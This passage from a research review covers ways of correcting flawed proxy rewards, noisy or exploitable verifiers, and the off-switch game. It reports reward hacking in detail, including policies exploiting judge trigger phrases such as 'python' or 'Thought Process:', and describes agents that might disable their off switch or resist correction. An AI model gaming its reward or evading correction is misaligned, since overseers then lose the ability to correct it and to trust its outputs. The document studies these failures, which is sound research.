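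The last two terms reflect an assumption that reward hacking mostly happens where the proxy reward is too high. The weight on each term is 10 divided by the number of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, so the weights shrink as data accumulates and the preferences can override the assumption.

A made-up example shows why it matters which score changes. An agent can take one of four routes, and the reference policy takes route C. The proxy scores A highest, so the first policy takes A, but the overseer prefers C. Both corrections in the table put C three points ahead of A, so they fit the overseer's choice equally well.

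| Route | Ground-truth reward | Proxy reward | Correction split between A and C | Correction to A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C (reference) | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

After the split correction, C has the highest score, so the agent takes C, as the reference policy does. The next comparison is between C and itself, so the agent can learn nothing more. After the correction to A only, the agent tries B, which is better than C. The overseer agrees with the proxy about B and C, so learning stops. The agent never finds D, the best route, because D never has the highest score.

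Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe cases of both kinds. If the best option has the second-highest proxy score, one comparison can be enough to find it. Choosing pairs at random among n options would take about n/2 comparisons on average to expose the same error. But if a mediocre option comes second, as in the table, the method can stop too early.

### What the guarantee covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The overseer already compared the two policies in the earlier round. Because the policy is optimal for the corrected reward, none of its trajectories scores lower than a reference trajectory under that reward. If the corrected reward also agrees with all the overseer's choices, the overseer cannot have preferred a reference trajectory to one of the policy's.

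The proof makes strong assumptions. The overseer must compare, without error, every pair of trajectories that the two policies can produce, and must choose based on regret, meaning how much each trajectory loses relative to optimal behaviour. The correction must reproduce every choice, and training must find the best policy for the corrected reward. In the main experiments, the simulated preferences were noisy and based on total reward, because regret took too much computation to calculate.

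The guarantee also compares the corrected policy with the reference policy, not with the policy the proxy alone would produce. If the proxy alone would produce a better policy than the reference, the correction could make the policy worse without violating the theorem, as long as the result didn't fall below the reference.

A second theorem limits the total regret during learning to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. It covers a variant that explores more when the comparisons with the reference policy are not informative enough, and it assumes the true return is linear in known features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left this exploration out of their main experiments because its calculations were intractable there.

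### Four repaired rewards

The main experiments used four tasks in which training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Behaviour learned from the proxy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
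| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Tomato garden | Counts tomatoes as watered if the agent stands at a sprinkler | The agent goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

The reference policies were modest. The insulin policy imitated a few demonstrations by a simple controller, and the garden policy had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. Policies trained on the corrected reward beat the reference policy in all four tasks, so the correction clearly improved on the uncorrected reward.

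Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compared their method with several alternatives:

- **A reward learned from scratch.** This used preferences but no proxy. The overseer compared the pairs of trajectories on which several reward models disagreed most, and some of these trajectories came from the reference policy.
- **Residual reward modelling.** This added a correction to the proxy, as Cao and colleagues do, but the overseer compared only trajectories from the current policy.
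- **The proxy with a constraint.** This used no preferences and penalised the agent for departing from the reference policy. The researchers chose the penalty with the help of the ground-truth reward, an advantage that their own method didn't have.
- **Combinations.** Two further methods applied such a constraint while learning either a whole reward or a correction.

After two rounds, reward repair was well ahead of all the alternatives in every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. These results came from three runs per method, so the researchers later retested the methods that use preferences with nine runs each. In every task except traffic, reward repair was significantly better than each rival in at least one round, and no rival was significantly better after the first round of comparisons.

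In the garden, the reward learned from scratch failed because it gave points for standing on any tomato square. It had learned this from 1,800 comparisons, in which trajectories that visited more of these squares were usually preferred. The agent therefore stayed at one tomato, even though the ground-truth reward counts only the first visit to each tomato.

Residual reward modelling failed because its data covered too little of the garden. The first policy headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The overseer preferred trajectories that visited more of these tomatoes, so the correction further increased the reward for that route, and the agent never explored the other half of the garden. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method worked for Cao and colleagues because the prior rewards in their robot tasks already led the robots towards the goal.

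The researchers tested the two parts of their method separately. With the ordinary preference loss, reward repair did worse and was less stable in every task. Residual reward modelling with the new loss still needed more data than the full method, except in traffic. Both the choice of comparisons and the rule for learning from them therefore mattered. The new loss has two extra terms, L⁺ and L⁻. Removing L⁺ hurt most in the pandemic task, and removing L⁻ hurt most in the insulin task. Removing either one made no difference in the other two tasks.

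### Where the repair stops working

The method works even with a poor reference policy. A randomly initialised one worked nearly as well as the ones in the main experiments, since the reference policy is used for contrast rather than imitation. The method also worked with proxies that gave too little reward for good behaviour, although the repair took longer in the garden.

But the proxy has to contain some information about the goal. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the garden's proxy with a random neural network, the repaired reward no longer led to near-optimal behaviour. They suggest learning a reward from scratch in such cases. Performance in the garden also fell when they doubled the noise setting for the overseer's preferences. At the doubled setting, a pair that the overseer would have judged correctly 90% of the time is judged correctly 75% of the time.

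A repaired reward can also fail later. The researchers used the final rewards to train new policies for longer. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but it eventually declined in the insulin task, probably because longer training produced behaviour unlike any the overseer had compared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

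All these experiments used a simulated overseer. In the pandemic task, a person would have had to compare 6,241 pairs of 192-step lockdown histories in each round. The experiments show what reasonably accurate comparisons can achieve, but not whether people could provide them.

### Correcting actions with an imperfect labeler

An overseer can also point out a better action, which is usually easier than demonstrating a whole task. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines such advice with a proxy reward in a method called ICoPro. A labeler looks at a short stretch of the agent's behaviour and may replace one of its actions. The labels cover at most 1% of the agent's steps.

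The agent uses Q-learning and normally takes the action a with the highest estimated value Q(s, a) in its current state s. If the labeler recommends action a_L, training reduces the loss

max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_L, a)] − Q(s, a_L)

where l is 0 for the recommended action and a fixed margin C for every other action. Suppose accelerating has a value of 5, braking has a value of 4, the labeler recommends braking and C is 1. The loss is then (5 + 1) − 4 = 2, and it reaches zero only when braking leads by at least 1.

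ICoPro first trains on the labels alone. It then trains on the proxy reward and the labels together, which spreads each label's effect to the states that lead up to it. In unlabeled states, it also uses the agent's earlier choices as provisional labels, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on Atari games. The ground-truth reward was the game score, while the proxy recorded only whether the score had gone up or down, so a gain of 10 points counted as much as a gain of 200. Another trained agent served as the labeler. The table gives average scores with the larger of two label budgets. The proxy-only agents used Rainbow, a standard form of Q-learning, and the third column shows the better of two methods that learn only from corrective actions.

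| Game | Proxy alone | Corrective actions alone | ICoPro | Labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Boxing | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Battlezone | 17,058 | 16,573 | 20,030 | 24,485 |
| Frostbite | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 | 5,648 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| MsPacman | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 | 3,540 |

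ICoPro beat the proxy reward alone in all seven games and corrective actions alone in six. With fewer labels, it still beat the proxy in six games, but in Hero it scored 17,863 against the proxy's 19,414. ICoPro's scores there varied between runs by more than this gap.

The table mainly shows that good advice speeds up learning. It is weaker evidence that corrections can repair a flawed goal, because the labeler had also trained with Rainbow on the same up-or-down proxy. The labeler's higher scores must therefore come from something like longer training, not from a better reward.

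The driving experiments are a better test of whether corrections can repair a flawed reward, because the labeler had trained on a fuller reward than most of the agents received. With 1,500 corrective actions, ICoPro performed as well as the labeler under each of several flawed proxy rewards, while agents trained on the proxy alone were unstable and often converged on poor driving.

Another way of combining corrections with the proxy reward did much worse. Jiang and colleagues adapted a method that pushes the value of a recommended action towards 1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1. With the proxy reward added, it scored lower than the proxy alone in four of the seven Atari games, even with the larger label budget. In Hero it reached only 7,729. They blame the fixed targets, which don't adapt to the size of a game's rewards. The margin in ICoPro constrains only the difference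 between the two values, so the proxy can still set their general level.

The proxy reward can also make up for bad advice. In three environments, ICoPro's performance held up when up to a quarter of the recommended actions were random. When half were random, the agent could still do much better than the labeler. Jiang and colleagues argue that this works because the labeler and the proxy are usually wrong in different situations. They do not prove when this is true, and if the labeler recommends the same wrong action that the proxy rewards, neither can correct the other.

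Jiang and colleagues ran a small study with real people, using 500 corrective actions per task. In the driving task, the proxy reward penalised only crashes. ICoPro learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that learned from the corrective actions alone. They report that Rainbow never learned this style of driving from the proxy reward alone. In Pong, ICoPro scored 7.8 and the agent that learned only from corrective actions scored −11.3.

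### Keeping a reward model within bounds

People who train language models face a similar choice between two flawed signals. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers and a reward model on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The best verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones, often because of their format. The reward model, with a low threshold, accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

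In a weighted sum of the verifier's and reward model's scores, the reward model can outweigh the verifier because its scores have no fixed scale. Suppose the verifier gives a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, while the reward model gives them 2 and 6. With equal weights, the right answer earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 and the wrong one earns 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.

HERO, the method of Tao and colleagues, prevents this by sorting the responses first. It puts the accepted and rejected responses to a prompt into separate groups and rescales the reward-model scores within each group:

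- rejected: −α + 2α × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
- accepted: 1 − β + 2β × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With α = β = 0.05, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Three rejected responses with reward model scores of 2, 5 and 8 would receive −0.05, 0 and 0.05. The reward model can rank responses within each group but can't move a rejected response above an accepted one. This ranking is most useful when the verifier accepts all the responses to a prompt or rejects them all, because GRPO would learn nothing from the verifier alone. HERO also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely.

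Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about four billion parameters, on three sets of problems. Each cell gives the average score on easy-to-verify tests, then on hard-to-verify tests. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-verify tests and 47.1 on the hard-to-verify tests.

| Training problems | Verifier alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
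| Easy to verify | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Models trained with HERO scored higher than those trained with the verifier alone in every comparison. When the training problems were hard to verify, training with the verifier alone slightly lowered the model's score on the easy tests, while training with HERO raised it by nearly nine points. A second, weaker model also averaged about 2 to 7 points higher with HERO in all three settings.

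Simply adding the two signals worked poorly. Tao and colleagues tried three weights when training on the easy-to-verify problems, and reported results for the easy-to-verify tests and one of the two hard-to-verify tests.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | One hard-to-verify test |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, 10% verifier | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, 50% verifier | 58.7 | 61.4 |
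| Sum, 90% verifier | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without extra weight on varied prompts | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best sum of the verifier and the reward model was only 0.4 points better than the verifier alone on each measure, and the other two sums were worse. HERO used the same verifier and reward model, so the large difference comes from how it combines them. HERO kept most of its gain without the extra weight on varied prompts. A reward model ten times larger made little difference, with scores of 62.8 and 71.4. Ranking the rejected responses helped more than ranking the accepted ones, which makes sense if some rejected answers are right or nearly right.

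The verifier also protects against reward hacking. In a separate experiment, Tao and colleagues trained a model on hard-to-verify problems using only the reward model's scores. The average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost to zero by step 150.

HERO's bounds preserve the verifier's decisions, including the wrong ones. In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, a copied hint with the correct last two digits would still earn at least 0.95, and an answer the verifier rejects would earn at most 0.05. A better reward model could not change this, because its score only adjusts the reward within those bounds.

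## How accurate does a correction have to be?

Most corrections, like HERO, leave some mistakes in the reward that the policy learns from. How much harm these mistakes do depends largely on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Language models have learned well from a verifier that was wrong 20% of the time, but have lost nearly all their ability when trained with one that was almost always right at first.

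### The factor J

An accepted error is also known as a false positive, and a correct response that the verifier rejects is a false negative. Let FPR be the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts and FNR the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong response earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

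Statisticians call J Youden's index. If the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward from the verifier is

expected reward = FPR + J × true reward

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that the constant FPR disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. This leaves the true signal multiplied by J.

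Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J is 0.7. Correct responses earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. If half the responses are correct, the overall average is 0.55, so correct responses average 0.35 above it and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect verifier, both gaps would be 0.5, so this verifier's signal is 70% as strong.

In the penalty example at the start, a monitor flagged hacks at rate r and correct responses at rate f. Its FPR was 1 − r, the share of hacks it missed, and its FNR was f, so J was r − f. When a verifier supplies the whole reward, any positive J favours correct responses. A correction to an existing reward needs a higher J because it also has to overcome the proxy's error. With the example's penalty of 0.5, J had to exceed 0.4.

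### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO learns from a verifier whose errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. If p is the probability of a wrong response, then in the simplest case

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which appears because GRPO divides by it. Every factor except J is positive, so wrong responses become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative, and nothing changes if J is zero.

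To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests and then changed some of the verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows the results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

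| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning slowed as J fell, nearly stopped when J reached zero, and reversed when J was negative. Even at a J of −0.1, the model lost almost all of its ability.

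According to the theory, noise with a positive J slows training but doesn't change where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. Their experiment can't confirm that the noisy runs would catch up, because training stopped while they were still behind. The theory makes an exception for training with a KL penalty, which holds the policy at a point that depends on J, so more training would not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), that used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random errors in that study lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending partly on the model.

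In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, faster progress when there are no false negatives. The σ in the equation above gives a better explanation. Early in training, most responses are wrong, so a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong responses gives many rewards, which makes σ large and each reward count for little. A verifier that accepts no wrong responses and only 30% of correct ones gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward counts for more. If 87% of responses are wrong, J/σ is about 0.7 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. With groups of eight responses, as in the experiment, the same calculation gives a smaller difference in the same direction, about 0.6 against 0.75.

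### When imperfect verifiers were good enough

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training could tolerate a lot of noise. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for a prompt's whole group of responses. Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. With 20% of groups reversed, the score was within 1 percentage point of that. With 30% reversed, it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. They used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

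Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild kind of noise. It reverses every comparison in that group, so at a 20% rate, four groups push the policy in the right direction for each one that pushes it equally hard in the wrong direction. The net push is 60% of full strength, which equals J. Reversing the results of individual responses did more damage: at a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversed groups and 0.900 without noise.

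The researchers also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted their results. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best score was 0.871. With a judge of four billion parameters, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. That was still well above the untrained model's 0.487. Random noise of a similar size would not explain the decline.

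A second study, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with a judge checking each response against a list of criteria. It tried a range of judges and had three leading models score the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each setting, and grading with Gemma cost about 99% less than grading with the leading models.

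A judge's agreement with the leading models did not reliably predict how well it trained a policy. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B had nearly the same agreement score, about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with Gemma as the judge produced some of the best results, while training with Qwen3-8B as the judge left models below their starting scores. The leading models cost too much to use as training judges, so the study did not test how much better they would have been.

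Other results look even harder to reconcile. Gupta and Joshi cite *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), by Lv and colleagues. When the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions in that study, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without noise. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. In *VerifyBench* (2025), Yan and colleagues found that judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, describes a policy trained with a judge that often accepted empty phrases. Eventually, about 94% of the policy's responses contained only the words "Thought Process:".

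### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Separating random errors from exploitable ones resolves much of this conflict. Random errors occur at a constant rate during training, while exploitable errors depend on a feature that the policy can learn to add to its responses. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two by adding known errors to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps, then measured the percentage of new problems each solved.

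| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
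| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors were very frequent but did limited damage. The exploitable false positives did far more damage, and the effect depended on what the models had to do to trigger them. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of their responses and otherwise reasoned much as before. Soon nearly every response earned the full reward, so rewards within a group barely differed and learning stalled. When the trigger was "python", the models began writing what looked like code, followed by a made-up output, and lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

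A high J at the start of training does not rule this out. Suppose 5% of responses contain a trigger and are always wrong, while 20% of the others are correct. The verifier's only mistake is accepting every response with the trigger. At the start it accepts only about 6% of wrong responses, so J is 0.94. But a response with the trigger always gets a reward of 1, while the others average 0.2, so training favours the trigger. If the policy eventually uses it every time, accuracy is zero and the verifier accepts every wrong response.

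Egashira and colleagues propose a measure that takes the trigger into account. They score all responses with the perfect verifier and calculate how far the responses that contain the trigger are above or below average. They call this the conditional advantage. They then trained OLMo3-7B many times, each time with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of the results were:

| Phrase that triggers acceptance | Responses with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
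|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Rewarding a phrase that appeared alongside correct reasoning led to a plateau. Rewarding a common phrase that appeared alongside poor reasoning led to collapse, because the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. A rarer phrase that also appeared alongside poor reasoning did no harm, because the model learned to solve the problems before it learned to use the phrase. The same verifier can therefore be dangerous for one policy and safe for another. When the researchers used the "python" error with a model that had already learned to follow instructions, the model never produced the word and learned normally.

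Reducing the number of errors can make the result worse. One verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. The researchers then removed the errors on one side, so that the wrong answers it accepted were, for example, all too high. The verifier now made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models did worse, particularly OLMo3-7B, probably because the remaining errors all pushed them in the same direction.

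Making the error less consistent helped. When "python" triggered acceptance only half the time, a correct answer earned twice as much reward on average as the trigger. The models did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. When "python" triggered acceptance 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely.

False negatives were much less dangerous because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo3-7B added repetitive words that confused the language detector. But if a verifier rejects every answer to some kind of question, no change in the policy's answers can help, so it learns nothing about that kind of question.

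Occasionally using the perfect verifier, which adds outside knowledge as an audit does, repaired some of the damage. Using it in one step out of ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Leaky tests in real use

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, the set of Python problems used in the first study by Plesner and colleagues. Each problem has about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems with these tests, and trained it again with about a hundred extra tests per problem in place of the originals. The extra tests act as a correction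 to the original reward, so this is a direct comparison of corrected and uncorrected training.

The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But on new problems, scored with the extra tests, the models trained with the correction did only 0.20 points better. The analysis Zhang had specified in advance put the upper bound on this gap at 0.75 points. For two other small models, the gap also stayed within the 1.5-point limit set before the experiment.

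About 15% of the accepted programs failed the extra tests, and this share did not grow during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that failed and judged 48% of them to be wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

These errors were persistent, because the same wrong program passes every time, but they were hard to exploit. In the most common group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. If a prompt's responses include both a correct program and an accepted wrong one, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, by contrast, copying the hint worked on every prompt, so hacking became the dominant behaviour.

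The result covers models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters and a few hundred training steps. Training raised scores on new MBPP problems by less than three points under either set of tests, so the errors had little learning to disrupt. A larger model might find a trick that works on many problems. Where no such trick exists, a large error rate can do little harm, and removing the errors may bring little benefit.

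### An accurate reward can still teach slowly

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor basis for training.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, from best to worst, which ranks them correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which swaps the last two. The variance of the scores is about 0.00007 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. The first model gives the policy almost no push towards the best response, while the second gives it a strong one.

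Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, if other factors stay the same. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to improve the policy than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. It is enough for the inaccurate model to score one good response much higher than all the others.

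To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model, with several reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. They rescaled all the rewards to make the comparison fair. One reward kept the ground truth's ranking but moved the scores closer together. It had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11, but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. The best of the ordinary reward models ranked only about 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, but had a variance of about 0.6. In the first two passes through the data, training on a proxy reward model raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself.

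This advantage was temporary. With longer training on a proxy, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking, so accuracy still mattered. Across the reward models, the early increase in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

The proofs assume continuous training with exact gradients, while real training uses samples. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate models also assumes that each response has its own adjustable score, so learning about one response doesn't directly affect another. The main experiments used RLOO, which does not divide rewards by their standard deviation as GRPO does. That division would largely cancel the effect of shrinking all the differences between rewards by the same factor.

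### When a wrong reward helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and show that some errors can speed up learning. Their explanation starts from how policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change a policy. The policy assigns each response y a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the simplest case, the score changes at the rate

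probability of y × (reward of y − average reward)

A common response with a fairly good reward can gain probability much faster than a rare response with an excellent one. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. The remaining 79% is spread over many bad responses with a reward of −1.

| | Average reward | Change in score of best response | Change in score of mediocre response |
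|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −0.62 | +0.016 | +0.284 |
| Mediocre response wrongly given −1 | −0.98 | +0.020 | −0.004 |

With the wrong reward, only the best response's score rises, but with the true rewards the mediocre response's score rises too, about 17 times as fast. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, the best response then becomes even rarer at first. Once the mediocre response has nearly all the probability, the average reward is about 0.8, only 0.2 below the best response's reward. If the best response's probability has fallen to 0.1% by then, its score rises at a rate of just 0.0002, and the policy can stay stuck on the mediocre response for a long time.

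Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. They sort errors by their effects:

- **Harmful errors** include a very high reward for a bad response, which leads to reward hacking. A moderate reward for a common bad response can also do harm, because the policy may get stuck there.
- **Benign errors** have almost no effect. Examples are a wrong reward for a response that the policy almost never gives, or one that is still below the average reward, as long as the response isn't the best one.
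- **Beneficial errors** give a low reward to a mediocre response that would otherwise attract the policy.

The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy with fixed features for each response. The proof of the delay also assumes that the responses have nothing in common. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, learning the mediocre one need not delay learning the best.

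An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B showed the effect in a real language model. Each prompt included two instructions about the response's form, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and nothing otherwise. When one instruction was much easier for the untrained model, partial credit sometimes taught it only that one, while the stricter reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. But the difference in difficulty doesn't reliably predict which reward works better, because in some other cases with one easy instruction, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

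Shang and colleagues also used the theory to design a better measure of accuracy for reward models. It ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses still score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to move the policy toward them. In tests with four language models and 13 reward models, the new measure usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

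## Should an agent accept correction from a human who knows less?

The errors in the last section entered through the reward, and training spread them over many later actions. An overseer can also stop a single action before it happens, as the person watching the Atari games did. The Atari agent had no way to refuse, but a more capable agent might be able to, for instance by disabling its off switch. Several researchers have therefore asked when an agent that pursues the human's interests does better by accepting correction. The baseline is acting without asking, which corresponds to training on the uncorrected reward. Deferring to the human improves on this baseline only if the human's decision adds information the agent lacks.

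### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it, and the robot's goal is to get the human as much value as possible. It has three options:

- **Act at once.** This bypasses the human and yields U.
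- **Propose the action and wait.** The human either permits it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- **Switch itself off.** This yields 0.

A rational human permits the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The human's choice provides such information because it reveals the sign of U.

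Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once gives 2 on average, and waiting for a perfect human gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, for good and bad actions alike. Waiting then gives

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting gives more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the human flips a coin, e is 0.5 and waiting gives 1, so the robot does better by acting.

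The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that acting is a mistake. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot benefits from deferring if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be on its own. The table lists the average value for other cases.

| Probability that the action is good | Robot decides alone | Perfect human | Human wrong 10% of the time | Human wrong 30% of the time |
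|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

A robot that is certain of a human's preferences gains nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational human and loses something by deferring to anyone else. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates the human's preferences with a machine learning model. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

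The robot's uncertainty also has to be accurate. Suppose the true probability of a good action is 0.6 but the robot believes it is 0.95. It expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time, so it acts. On average it actually gets 2, when deferring would have given 5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that an agent with a wrong prior about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even if its designers built it to defer.

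### Mistakes that depend on the stakes

People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, or at least Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume so. In their model of an imperfect human,

P(human permits the action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

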